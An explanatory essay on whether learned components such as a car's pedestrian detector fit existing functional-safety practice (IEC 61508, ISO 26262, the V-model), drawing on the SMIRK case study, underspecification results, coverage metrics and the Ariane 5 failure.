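# Does machine learning need its own safety engineering?

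## What safety engineering does and what machine learning changes

Safety engineers try to keep machines, plants and vehicles from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. Their methods for software took shape around conventional software, which is built from a written specification. Somebody specifies what the software must do for each kind of input, programmers write code to meet that specification, and other people check the code against it. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples of inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a numerical model until its answers mostly match. A part of a system made this way is called a learned component. Developers are putting learned components into cars, medical imaging and avionics, and engineers disagree about whether they need new safety methods or careful use of the old ones.

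Automatic emergency braking can combine the two. A radar picks up an object ahead. Conventional software calculates how much road the car needs in order to stop, and compares that with the distance to the object. A learned component, the pedestrian detector, takes the camera image and outputs whether the object is a person. If the car is about to run out of road and the object is a person, the brakes go on. US regulators want emergency braking on every new light vehicle, and the rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) covers pedestrians as well as other vehicles. (Whether it will take effect by its September 2029 deadline, and in what form, is uncertain, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown explained in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).)

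*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a braking system of roughly this design that the researchers built for a driving simulator and published with its safety documentation. Its conventional software calculates time to collision rather than stopping distance, and passes the camera image to the detector when less than four seconds remain. The researchers checked the four-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds, so the two calculations serve much the same purpose.

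### Tolerable risk

Safety engineering takes its vocabulary from international standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508, defines harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk.

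Those definitions don't require zero risk. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. Commercial jets, for example, are extraordinarily safe but still carry some risk. The report notes that their fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person flying every day could expect about 25,000 years to pass before a fatal accident. How much risk is tolerable also depends on the context. The Wright brothers accepted far more than an airline passenger would today.

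The braking system has two hazards, and reducing one tends to increase the other. It can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake hard for something that isn't one, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, since the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing when the car suddenly stops itself. Either hazard is easy to eliminate alone. For example, a car that never brakes automatically has no ghost braking. Engineers have to reduce both hazards to a tolerable level at once.

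Any claim about risk must also state the conditions under which it holds. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions that engineers design it for and permit it to work in. Borg and colleagues chose a very small domain: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright rather than lying in the road.

### Functional safety and its grades

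Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical and programmable systems working correctly. It covers failures such as a braking system not responding, but not other safety problems such as a bonnet edge that cuts a pedestrian.

Engineers specify what a safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC's overview of the standard (2022) gives the example of a valve on a pressure vessel. The valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and it must be reliable enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers get the first requirement from a hazard analysis and the second from a risk assessment. They express the required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The SIL applies to the function, but it also determines how rigorously engineers must develop whatever carries the function out. The bands below come from IEC's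 overview and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

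The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. Suppose a machine would kill one person every ten years without protection. A safety function with a factor of 80, which is SIL 1, would reduce that to one death every 800 years.

The two failure columns apply to different kinds of function. HSE, the British safety regulator, uses probability of failure on demand for functions that rarely have to act, and failures per hour for functions that act continuously or often. Emergency braking needs both measures, because missing a pedestrian is a failure on demand, while ghost braking happens without any demand and is more naturally counted per hour of driving.

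Carmakers use ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and replaces the SILs with four grades, A to D, of which D is the strictest.

### Failures with a rate and failures with a cause

A solder joint in a car's radar cracks after six years of vibration. Nobody could have predicted which car it would happen to, but a manufacturer with a hundred thousand radars in service can estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of cracked radars by the total hours of operation. This is a random hardware failure, which comes from physical wear or disturbance and has a measurable rate. O'Reilly's *Systematic Failures, Especially Software*, a chapter of a reliability handbook, associates these failures with the stretch of a product's life in which the rate stays roughly constant. With a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that a part survives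 $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and engineers can use this to calculate the reliability of whole systems. They can also calculate how much redundancy helps. If each of two radars fails on one demand in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail together on one demand in a million.

Now suppose a programmer writes the braking formula for speeds in metres per second, but the software receives them in kilometres per hour. Every car with that software calculates the wrong distance from its first day on the road. A second computer running the same code gives the same wrong answer, so this redundancy does not help. This is a systematic failure: a design or development mistake produces it whenever the triggering conditions occur. Those conditions can be obscure. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia's examples include particular combinations of inputs, environmental conditions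 and incomplete sensor data.

According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the certification firm exida, the committees that wrote the standards decided to count random failures in the probability calculation and leave out systematic ones. They reasoned that a design mistake can be fixed for good once found, so, unlike cracking solder, it has no ongoing failure rate. IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a developer who has met all the standard's requirements claim the target figure for a safety function. A SIL 3 claim for software therefore mostly means that its makers followed the practices that experienced engineers associate with software of that quality, not that anyone measured a rate of one failure in ten thousand demands.

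Those practices concentrate on the early stages of a project because many failures originate there. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to the specification and more than 60% to mistakes already present before the system entered service. The incidents came from chemical plants and machinery, and the sample is small, so the percentages are rough. The finding has mixed implications for machine learning, because all the later checks rely on a written specification, but the specification is also where the largest share of the mistakes were.

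### The stopping-distance calculation in the V-model

Rigorous development is usually drawn as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to implementation, and the right arm goes back up through levels of testing, each matched to the document opposite it. This arrangement is meant to find mistakes early, because those found late cost far more to fix.

For the braking calculation the requirement might read: on dry asphalt, at any speed up to 70 km/h, signal the brakes when the distance to the object falls to the stopping distance. The design turns this into a formula,

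$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² (illustrative values), a car at 70 km/h needs about 29 metres. Implementation is the code that computes $d$.

Verification checks whether the code meets the specification. Reviewers read the code line by line, and testers enter 0 km/h, 70 km/h and values just either side of the limits, then compare each result with the formula. For a function this small, someone could prove the code correct for every permitted speed. Validation checks whether the specification itself was right, which requires driving the car at a dummy. If it rains on the day of the test, deceleration drops to 4 m/s², the car needs about 53 metres to stop, and it hits the dummy even though the code meets the specification. The engineers then return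 to the top of the left arm and either add the road surface to the requirement or restrict the operating domain to dry roads.

At the end, the developers assemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence includes test results and reviews, most of which count as evidence only because there was a document to compare the code with.

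### The detector

Nobody can write the matching document for the detector, because there is no formula for determining from an image's pixels whether it shows a pedestrian. So the engineers use supervised learning. They gather images, label each one with the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust the millions of numerical parameters in a neural network to reduce its errors on those images. They then use the network on images outside that set.

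That last step makes the method inductive, since it goes from cases already examined to cases nobody has examined. Even if every training label is correct and the network reproduces them all, it can still classify the next pedestrian as background. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues generated their images from eight human figures in the simulator. The figures in the development data were two men and a woman in various clothes, while the final verification data contained a businesswoman, a construction worker and a child. The detector therefore had to generalise from three adults to a child.

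Conventional software also relies on induction. The 8 m/s² in the braking formula comes from test drives, and future roads may not resemble past ones. But an engineer can find, question and change that one number, whereas what the detector has learned from its data is spread over all its parameters, none of which has a meaning on its own.

Borg and colleagues wrote several requirements for the detector, including that it must not miss more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The camera delivers ten images a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in another. The requirement on the braking calculation fixes the right answer for every speed, whereas the 7% requirement does not specify which pedestrians the detector may miss.

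SMIRK's requirement is also unusual in functional safety because it sets a rate for systematic failures, whereas the standards committees reserved rates for hardware. The detector's misses are systematic because, once training has stopped, it gives the same output for the same image every time. The National Academies committee concludes that the accumulated techniques against systematic failures in software are not generally compatible with technologies that don't start from a specification.

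### The argument and three replies to it

From here it is a short way to an argument for accepting learned components on a different footing:

1. Learned components get their behaviour from examples.
2. They therefore fail differently from conventional software.
3. Methods built for written specifications therefore do not cover them.
4. Conventional methods never gave full guarantees either.
5. So acceptance should rest on demonstrated failure rates.

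The opening premise is close to a definition, but the two "therefores" each need evidence. Components with different origins might still fail in similar ways, and much of safety engineering, such as hazard analysis, never depended on having a specification for every part. The premise about guarantees lowers the standard a learned component has to meet, because the old standard was never as high as it looked. Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion also requires that somebody can demonstrate a low enough rate and that the rate will hold once the car is on the road. Someone who doubts that could accept every premise and conclude instead that the detector should never make the final decision on braking.

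There are three competing positions on what to do. The first, held by the National Academies committee among others, is that existing practice does not fit components without a specification, and that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers must develop a replacement together. The second is to surround the component with conventional safeguards. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, takes this approach, treating every learned model as an unreliable part and relying on the design of the surrounding system for safety. The third, held by Borg and colleagues among others, is to adapt existing standards, keeping requirements, verification and the safety case but extending them to cover the training data and the trained model.

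## Replacing a written specification with examples

One way to keep the old safety methods would be to write the pedestrian detector by hand. An engineer might start with the rule that a pedestrian is a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) discuss a nearly identical rule and list people it misses, such as someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is behind another object. The rule also wrongly includes a shop-window mannequin. More rules could handle some of the exceptions, but the engineer would still have to define words such as "leg" and "torso" in pixels, and a leg is no easier to define that way than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

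People may not rely on definitions either. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) cite psychological evidence that rules capture human categories only partly and that examples are needed for the rest. They suggest that perception may require learning.

Learning also gives better results. The best-known evidence is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 research groups competed each year to name the object in a photograph, with a thousand categories to choose from and five guesses allowed. The winners' error rate was about 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network and got it down to about 15%, and by 2015 the best entry was below 4%. (This doesn't quite compare learning with hand-written rules. The 2011 systems also learned from examples, but they learned from image features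 that people had designed, whereas the 2012 network learned the features too.)

Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to justify using machine learning. Under their proposal, engineers must program any safety requirement that can be completely specified. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" qualifies, because radar or lidar with ordinary signal processing can meet it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be completely specified. Sometimes a stricter requirement avoids the problem, since a car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for pedestrians. For emergency braking, this would have a serious drawback, because the car would also brake whenever the radar mistook a drain cover or overhead sign for an obstacle.

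### Data as the specification

The developers still express what they want from the detector, through images and labels. The National Academies committee describes the training examples as the component's specification. People who label the images decide whether a cyclist, a baby in a pram or a person on a billboard counts as a pedestrian. Each decision settles a requirement, and often the label is the only record of it. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists learning from examples as one of five problems for testing autonomous vehicles under the V-model. Testers of the detector would have labels in place of much of the document they normally check against.

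The examples can cover only a tiny part of what the camera might see. A greyscale picture of just 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than $10^{240}$ possible versions. Most are noise, but even the plausible road scenes are too many to collect. The committee notes that safety therefore depends on assuming a form of smoothness, in which an input that lies between two training examples should get a response between their labels.

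For stopping distances this is a good assumption. With the earlier figures for delay and deceleration, a car needs 11.0 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 22.4 metres from 60 km/h. Someone who knew only these two examples could take the midpoint, 16.7 metres, as the distance for 50 km/h. The formula gives 16.2 metres, so they would overestimate by half a metre, which is an error on the safe side. It is much less clear what lies between two photographs, because averaging the pixels of an adult and a child produces two overlaid images rather than a picture of a teenager.

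The training procedure fits the examples by making an average small. For $m$ examples $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$, it looks for a function $h$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $L$ measures how wrong each answer is. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains why a small average is not enough for safety. The examples may come from different conditions than those of actual use. Where there are no examples, the answer depends entirely on the built-in tendencies of the training method. $L$ is usually an abstract measure of error, whereas the human cost of a mistake depends on what the mistake was about. And a system that makes only a handful of decisions can do far worse on them than its long-run average.

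### Identical training, different components

A good average on fresh test data still leaves much about a model undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

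D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast that involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is how long they stay infectious. Researchers can estimate only the difference between the two terms from early case counts. For example, a growth rate of 0.3 per day fits $\beta = 0.8$ with an infectious period of 2 days and $\beta = 0.35$ with one of 20 days equally well. But the epidemic peaks with about 8% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 58% in the second (illustrative values). In their simulations, the forecast depended on which value of $D$ the researchers happened to start the fitting procedure from.

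They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting parameters. The researchers also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, which differed only in the random choices of the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on damaged versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

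| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored about the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, the spread in scores between ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on damaged ones. The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories.

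Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's average accuracy by about 56 points. That drop is much larger than the spread, and it should be the first concern for anyone thinking of putting the network in a car. The spread matters because it shows that the training data and test score didn't fully determine how the network behaves on pictures unlike its training data, and that part of this behavior depended on the random seed.

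D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a model intended for real medical use, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that its size didn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). Their results for a model that classifies skin conditions were weaker. Only one skin type showed variation between copies that was hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.03), and they call that analysis exploratory.

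Two copies of a conventional program compiled from the same source code should behave the same way, but two detectors trained on the same data may not, so a test of one detector is poor evidence about the other. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) similarly conclude in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers have to revalidate the whole system after every retraining, because they can't trace in detail what has changed.

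### What happens to the conventional checks

Traceability is the record that links each hazard to a requirement, and each requirement to the design and code that meet it. For the braking calculation, an engineer can follow this record down to a line of code. For the detector, the engineer can trace "detect pedestrians" up to the hazard of hitting one, but not down to any particular parameter in the network. Some methods highlight which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that nobody has shown these methods to be complete enough for traceability, and that developers mostly use them to improve networks rather than to assess safety.

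Code review is also difficult. Reviewers can read the program that runs the network and may find real mistakes in it, but the program is mostly multiplication and addition and would be much the same for a network that recognised cats instead of pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki argue that reviewers could spot bad logic without a specification if they could follow how the network reaches its answers, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. Reviewers can't do this because the network's parameters mean nothing to a reader.

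Branch coverage fails less obviously. A branch is a point where a program does one of two things depending on a condition, and branch coverage is the share of these alternatives that the tests have taken. If the braking software treats speeds below 5 km/h separately and no test uses such a speed, the testers know which case they have missed.

For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two neurons. One neuron computes $x - y$, the other computes $y - x$, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The program adds the two outputs and reports a pedestrian if the total is above 1. The code branches on whether a neuron's result is negative and on whether the total is above 1. With $x = 3$ and $y = 0$, the neurons compute 3 and −3, which covers both branches of the first condition, and the total of 3 produces a report. With $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, the total is 0 and there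 is no report. Testing these two inputs runs every line and takes every branch.

A network with a million neurons can run on the same loop and the same two conditions, so a few images can cover all of its code too, even if its parameters are random numbers. Branch coverage doesn't measure the parameters, which determine the network's behaviour.

Researchers have therefore proposed counting neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold, and Salay and Czarnecki list it as a possible substitute for branch coverage. It depends on the parameters, so two networks that run the same code can get different scores, and a neuron that no test activates is a sign that some learned behaviour is untested. But two inputs are also enough to give the tiny network full neuron coverage ($x = 3$, $y = 0$ activates one neuron, and $x = 0$, $y =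 3$ the other). A neuron also need not correspond to any case that matters on the road, whereas a programmer usually writes a branch because some case needs separate treatment. Neuron coverage is good evidence of thorough testing only if raising it helps testers find dangerous errors they would otherwise miss, and its definition doesn't guarantee that.

Unit tests keep more of their value, because the labels provide correct answers to compare with, but failures are difficult to handle. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed test as serious, at every grade, since developers can eliminate any software error on an input they already know about. But a learned component normally fails some of its tests, and retraining it to correct one answer may change others.

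Researchers also disagree about how to choose the tests. Salay and colleagues count boundary-value analysis (testing at a limit and just either side of it) among the techniques that apply unchanged, because testers can use it without knowing how a component works. Morikawa and Matsubara write that it cannot be applied at all. They seem to have different boundaries in mind. SMIRK's requirement mentions 50 metres, so testers can place a dummy at 49, 50 and 51 metres, but nobody can list the images that lie just either side of the line between pedestrian and background. In a later paper, Salay and Czarnecki write that the technique requires at least a partial specification, which supports this reading.

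### Counting the techniques in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 lists the techniques that carmakers should use at each grade. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 of them for individual components. They judged that about 40% of the 34 do not apply to learned components at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two things is irrelevant to a network. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step. The rest apply as they stand. For instance, testers can inject faults into a network by breaking connections between its neurons.

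This figure covers only the methods for individual software components, though Mohseni and colleagues give it as the share of software safety methods that do not apply. Some of the methods also fail to apply for reasons that have little to do with learning. Salay and colleagues found that the standard is biased towards one style of programming language, so it also fits badly with other mature kinds of conventional software. They recommend that the standard require the purpose of each technique instead of its details. The purpose of the variable-name rule, for instance, is to make software easier to understand. This change would remove the bias, but it wouldn't help the detector much, because a neural network is far harder to understand than a program with badly named variables.

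In the follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki separated two things that a learned component can lack: a specification, and an inside that people can interpret. For each case they calculated the share of methods that remain usable,

$$S = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m)}{\sum_m R(m)}$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works and 0 if it doesn't, and $R(m)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They averaged the results over the four grades. Verification here means checks such as reviews and code analysis, as distinct from running tests.

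| Component | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret it | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The pedestrian detector has no specification, and its workings aren't understood. The two researchers didn't score this combination, but a method would have to work without either, so at most 26% of verification and 52% of testing can remain. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgements of which methods apply. They are also weighted by the standard's recommendations, which were never meant to measure how much safety each method adds. The pattern still indicates that testing mainly needs a specification and barely depends on understanding the component, while verification needs both.

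### What carries over

Much less changes outside the component. Hazard analysis starts from what the vehicle might do to people, so both of SMIRK's hazards would be the same if programmers had written the detector. System-level requirements, such as braking for a pedestrian within the operating domain, can be written and tested as before.

Independent verification also applies to machine learning, but the verification team has more work to do. The National Academies committee wants the team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. In conventional software, independence prevents a programmer's misunderstanding from reappearing in the tests. For a learned component, it also prevents gaps in the training data from reappearing in the test data, as they easily can when one team collects all the images and sets some aside for testing.

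Configuration control, the practice of recording exactly which version of everything went into a product, also has to cover the images, the labels, the training code and the finished parameters. D'Amour and colleagues' results are a good reason to record the random seed too.

Varshney looked for continuity at a more general level. He took four strategies that engineers use in many fields and found a counterpart for each in machine learning:

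- *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when airship builders stop using hydrogen. The counterpart is to use models that people can interpret, and to exclude features that don't cause the outcome, so that quirks of the data can't influence the answer.
- *Safety reserves* are the extra strength that engineers build into a beam. The counterpart is to train for the worst plausible conditions. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown conditions of use, $R(h,\theta)$ for the model's expected error under them and $R^*(\theta)$ for the lowest error achievable by someone who knew them, the developer makes the largest value of $R(h,\theta)/R^*(\theta)$ as small as possible.
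- *Safe fail* means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like an electrical fuse. The counterpart is a reject option, where the model declines to answer and a person takes over.
- *Procedural safeguards* include audits, training and posted warnings. The counterparts are software that guides people through setting up a model properly, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect.

The mapping is better evidence that the old goals still make sense than that anyone can reach them. An interpretable model may be less accurate, as Varshney acknowledges, and for camera images the loss could be large. The reject option works better for a doctor who has time to look at a scan again than for a driver who has less than four seconds. It also relies on the model's confidence, which is usually treated as lowest near the boundary between two answers. That is reasonable where training examples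 are plentiful, but where there are none, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary. Distance from it then means little, and a model can give a confident answer for an input unlike any in its training data. Varshney advises always sending rare combinations of features to a person.

### The National Academies' revised V-model

The National Academies committee keeps the V-model in its 2025 report but changes the work on both arms. Design starts with a scenario catalogue, which divides the operating domain into situations meant to cover all of it. A self-driving car's catalogue would include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto an expressway, in different weather, with or without parked vehicles and cyclists.

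SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians shows why the division matters. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children. A detector that misses every child and 2% of adults has an overall miss rate of 6.9%, so it passes. Training encourages this result because it can lower the average error by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The same detector would fail a separate limit for scenarios with children.

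The designers then specify how much training data they need for each scenario and learned component, and how that data must vary. They collect a trial batch, train on growing portions of it and plot accuracy against the number of examples. These curves are often regular enough to extrapolate. In an illustrative case where four times the data halves the error and 40,000 images give an error of 4%, reaching 2% takes 160,000 images and reaching 0.5% takes about 2.6 million. At some point it becomes cheaper to tolerate the errors and handle them elsewhere in the system than to collect more data, so the committee treats the accuracy target as a trade-off.

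At the bottom of the V, where programmers would normally write code, the implementation team collects the data and trains the components. It can give errors in dangerous scenarios more weight than errors in harmless ones. It also calibrates each component's uncertainty. A detector is calibrated if, when it outputs a 90% probability of a pedestrian, a pedestrian is there 90% of the time. The rest of the system can use this probability. If the camera can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and look again from closer up instead of having to act on a plain yes or no.

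On the right arm, the separate verification team measures error rates and calibration for each scenario. It also looks for shortcuts, where a component has learned to rely on an accidental feature of the data. Two detectors also need testing, one that recognises when the car has left its operating domain and one that recognises kinds of object that were not in the training data. The second is awkward to build because once developers have collected examples of an unfamiliar object, they usually want to train on them, which makes the object familiar.

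This approach resembles conventional engineering in that a scenario catalogue is a written document that people can review, and each test corresponds to an entry in it. But the catalogue specifies the situations and the acceptable error in each, while the right answer for each image still comes from a label. The catalogue's writers can also leave something out. The committee suggests having several teams write requirements independently and comparing the results, which should catch one team's oversights but not those they all share. It presents the approach as promising but says that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

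### Incomplete specifications on both sides

A defender of the old methods could object that conventional requirements are incomplete too. The braking requirement in the previous section omitted rain, and the HSE study traced 44% of the incidents it examined to the specification. If conventional methods covered only components with complete specifications, they wouldn't cover much conventional software either.

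The two cases still differ, although the objection is right that completeness is the wrong test. When the dummy test failed in the rain, the engineers could see that the requirement mentioned only dry asphalt, and one change to it covered every speed. When the detector misses a child, its developers can add pictures of children and retrain, but they can't identify the gap beforehand or be sure afterwards that it has closed. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a specification is valuable because, unlike a set of examples, it applies to an unlimited number of cases, including ones nobody has looked at.

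They also show that a learned component can have some of this. A partial specification is a rule that every answer must satisfy, even if it doesn't settle what each answer should be. One of their examples is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This rule largely escapes the grounding problem, because conventional software can estimate an object's height from its distance and its size in the image, and it can then reject a "pedestrian" the size of a lorry. Another kind of rule is an invariance,

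$$F(g(I)) = F(I)$$

where $I$ is an image, $F$ is the detector's answer and $g$ is a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the contents of the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow. Testers can check an invariance on as many images as they like without labelling any of them. Engineers can also use partial specifications to choose training data and to check answers while the car is driving, and for some properties they can attempt a formal proof.

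The premise that conventional methods do not cover learned components is therefore too broad. It holds for most checks on the inside of the detector, much less for tests of its behaviour, and hardly at all for the analysis of the car around it. Partial specifications let conventional methods cover a little more, but they help least with the most important hazard, failing to detect a person. The height rule only prevents false alarms, and a detector can satisfy the invariance while missing a particular child wherever she stands in the picture, with or without snow.

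## How learned components fail compared with conventional software

A trained neural network usually gives the same answer to the same image every time, even though its training involves random choices. (Rounding can differ slightly between processors, and some systems deliberately pick among outputs at random.) People who think that learned components fail differently often start from the mistaken belief that neural networks behave randomly while conventional software does the same thing every time. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes a classifier's result on one input, which is either right or wrong, from its accuracy, which is a probability only because it describes a collection of inputs.

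Conventional software can fail at moments that look random. For example, a car's software may calculate time to collision by dividing the distance to an object by the closing speed. If the program doesn't check for zero before dividing, it will stop with an error when the car follows another at exactly the same speed. The mistake is in the code from the first day, but a driver might run into it twice a year and see no pattern.

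For either kind of component, let $F$ be the set of inputs that it gets wrong, and let $P(x)$ be the share of occasions on which input $x$ turns up. The failure rate is

$$p = \sum_{x \in F} P(x)$$

$F$ stays the same until somebody changes the component. The randomness comes from $P$, the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. So if learned components fail differently, the difference must lie in what $F$ looks like and how well engineers can find and shrink it.

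### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on the previous model, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over from the other. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. This part had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, and Ariane 5 used the same arrangement. The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit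 format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a number above 32,767.

Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The conversion failed, and the processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The standby unit couldn't take over because it had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go.

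The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail like this and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

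### Located bugs and scattered errors

For this mistake, $F$ can be described in one line as every flight in which the horizontal bias exceeds 32,767 while the alignment software is running. A learned component's errors have no such description. Training stops with some error left over, and the remaining mistakes are scattered among inputs that the component mostly gets right. Even very good networks can make many mistakes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on public leaderboards for ImageNet, with a single guess per picture, is 91.0%, which leaves 9 pictures in every 100 wrong.

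A learned component's errors tend to cluster where training examples are few or the image is hard to read, as when a pedestrian in dark clothes walks in front of a dark background. Testers can miss these clusters if they choose the wrong images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that the test subset most researchers use can leave out some of the most safety-critical pedestrians, and proposes tests that focus on people close to the car.

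Large conventional programs also contain many mistakes that nobody has found, so this is a difference of degree. But with enough effort, programmers can usually trace each one to particular lines of code or a gap in the specification.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee lists three causes. The training data may cover part of the operating domain poorly. They may come from a simulator, as SMIRK's did, and differ from what a real camera records. Or the mix of cases may change, which raises the error rate if rare cases neglected in training become common. The imaginary detector in the previous section missed every child and 2% of adults, for an overall miss rate of 6.9%. Outside a school, where half of the pedestrians might be children, its miss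 rate would be 51%.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured a drop of this sort in a driving simulator. They required YOLOv4, a popular object-detection network, to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the camera's frames. In 100 ordinary runs it was 99% reliable. In another 100 runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it failed 31 times. The researchers designed those runs to be difficult, and YOLOv4 dates from 2020, so 31% isn't an estimate of how often current detectors fail on real roads.

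Developers can do much better against a shift they expect. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks on versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, that have ordinary damage such as blur and noise. In an August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, the best network scored 92.8% on the damaged pictures and 96.6% on clean ones. That 3.8-point drop is far smaller than the 56 points ResNet-50 lost to pixelation on ImageNet, although the pictures and the kinds of damage differ.

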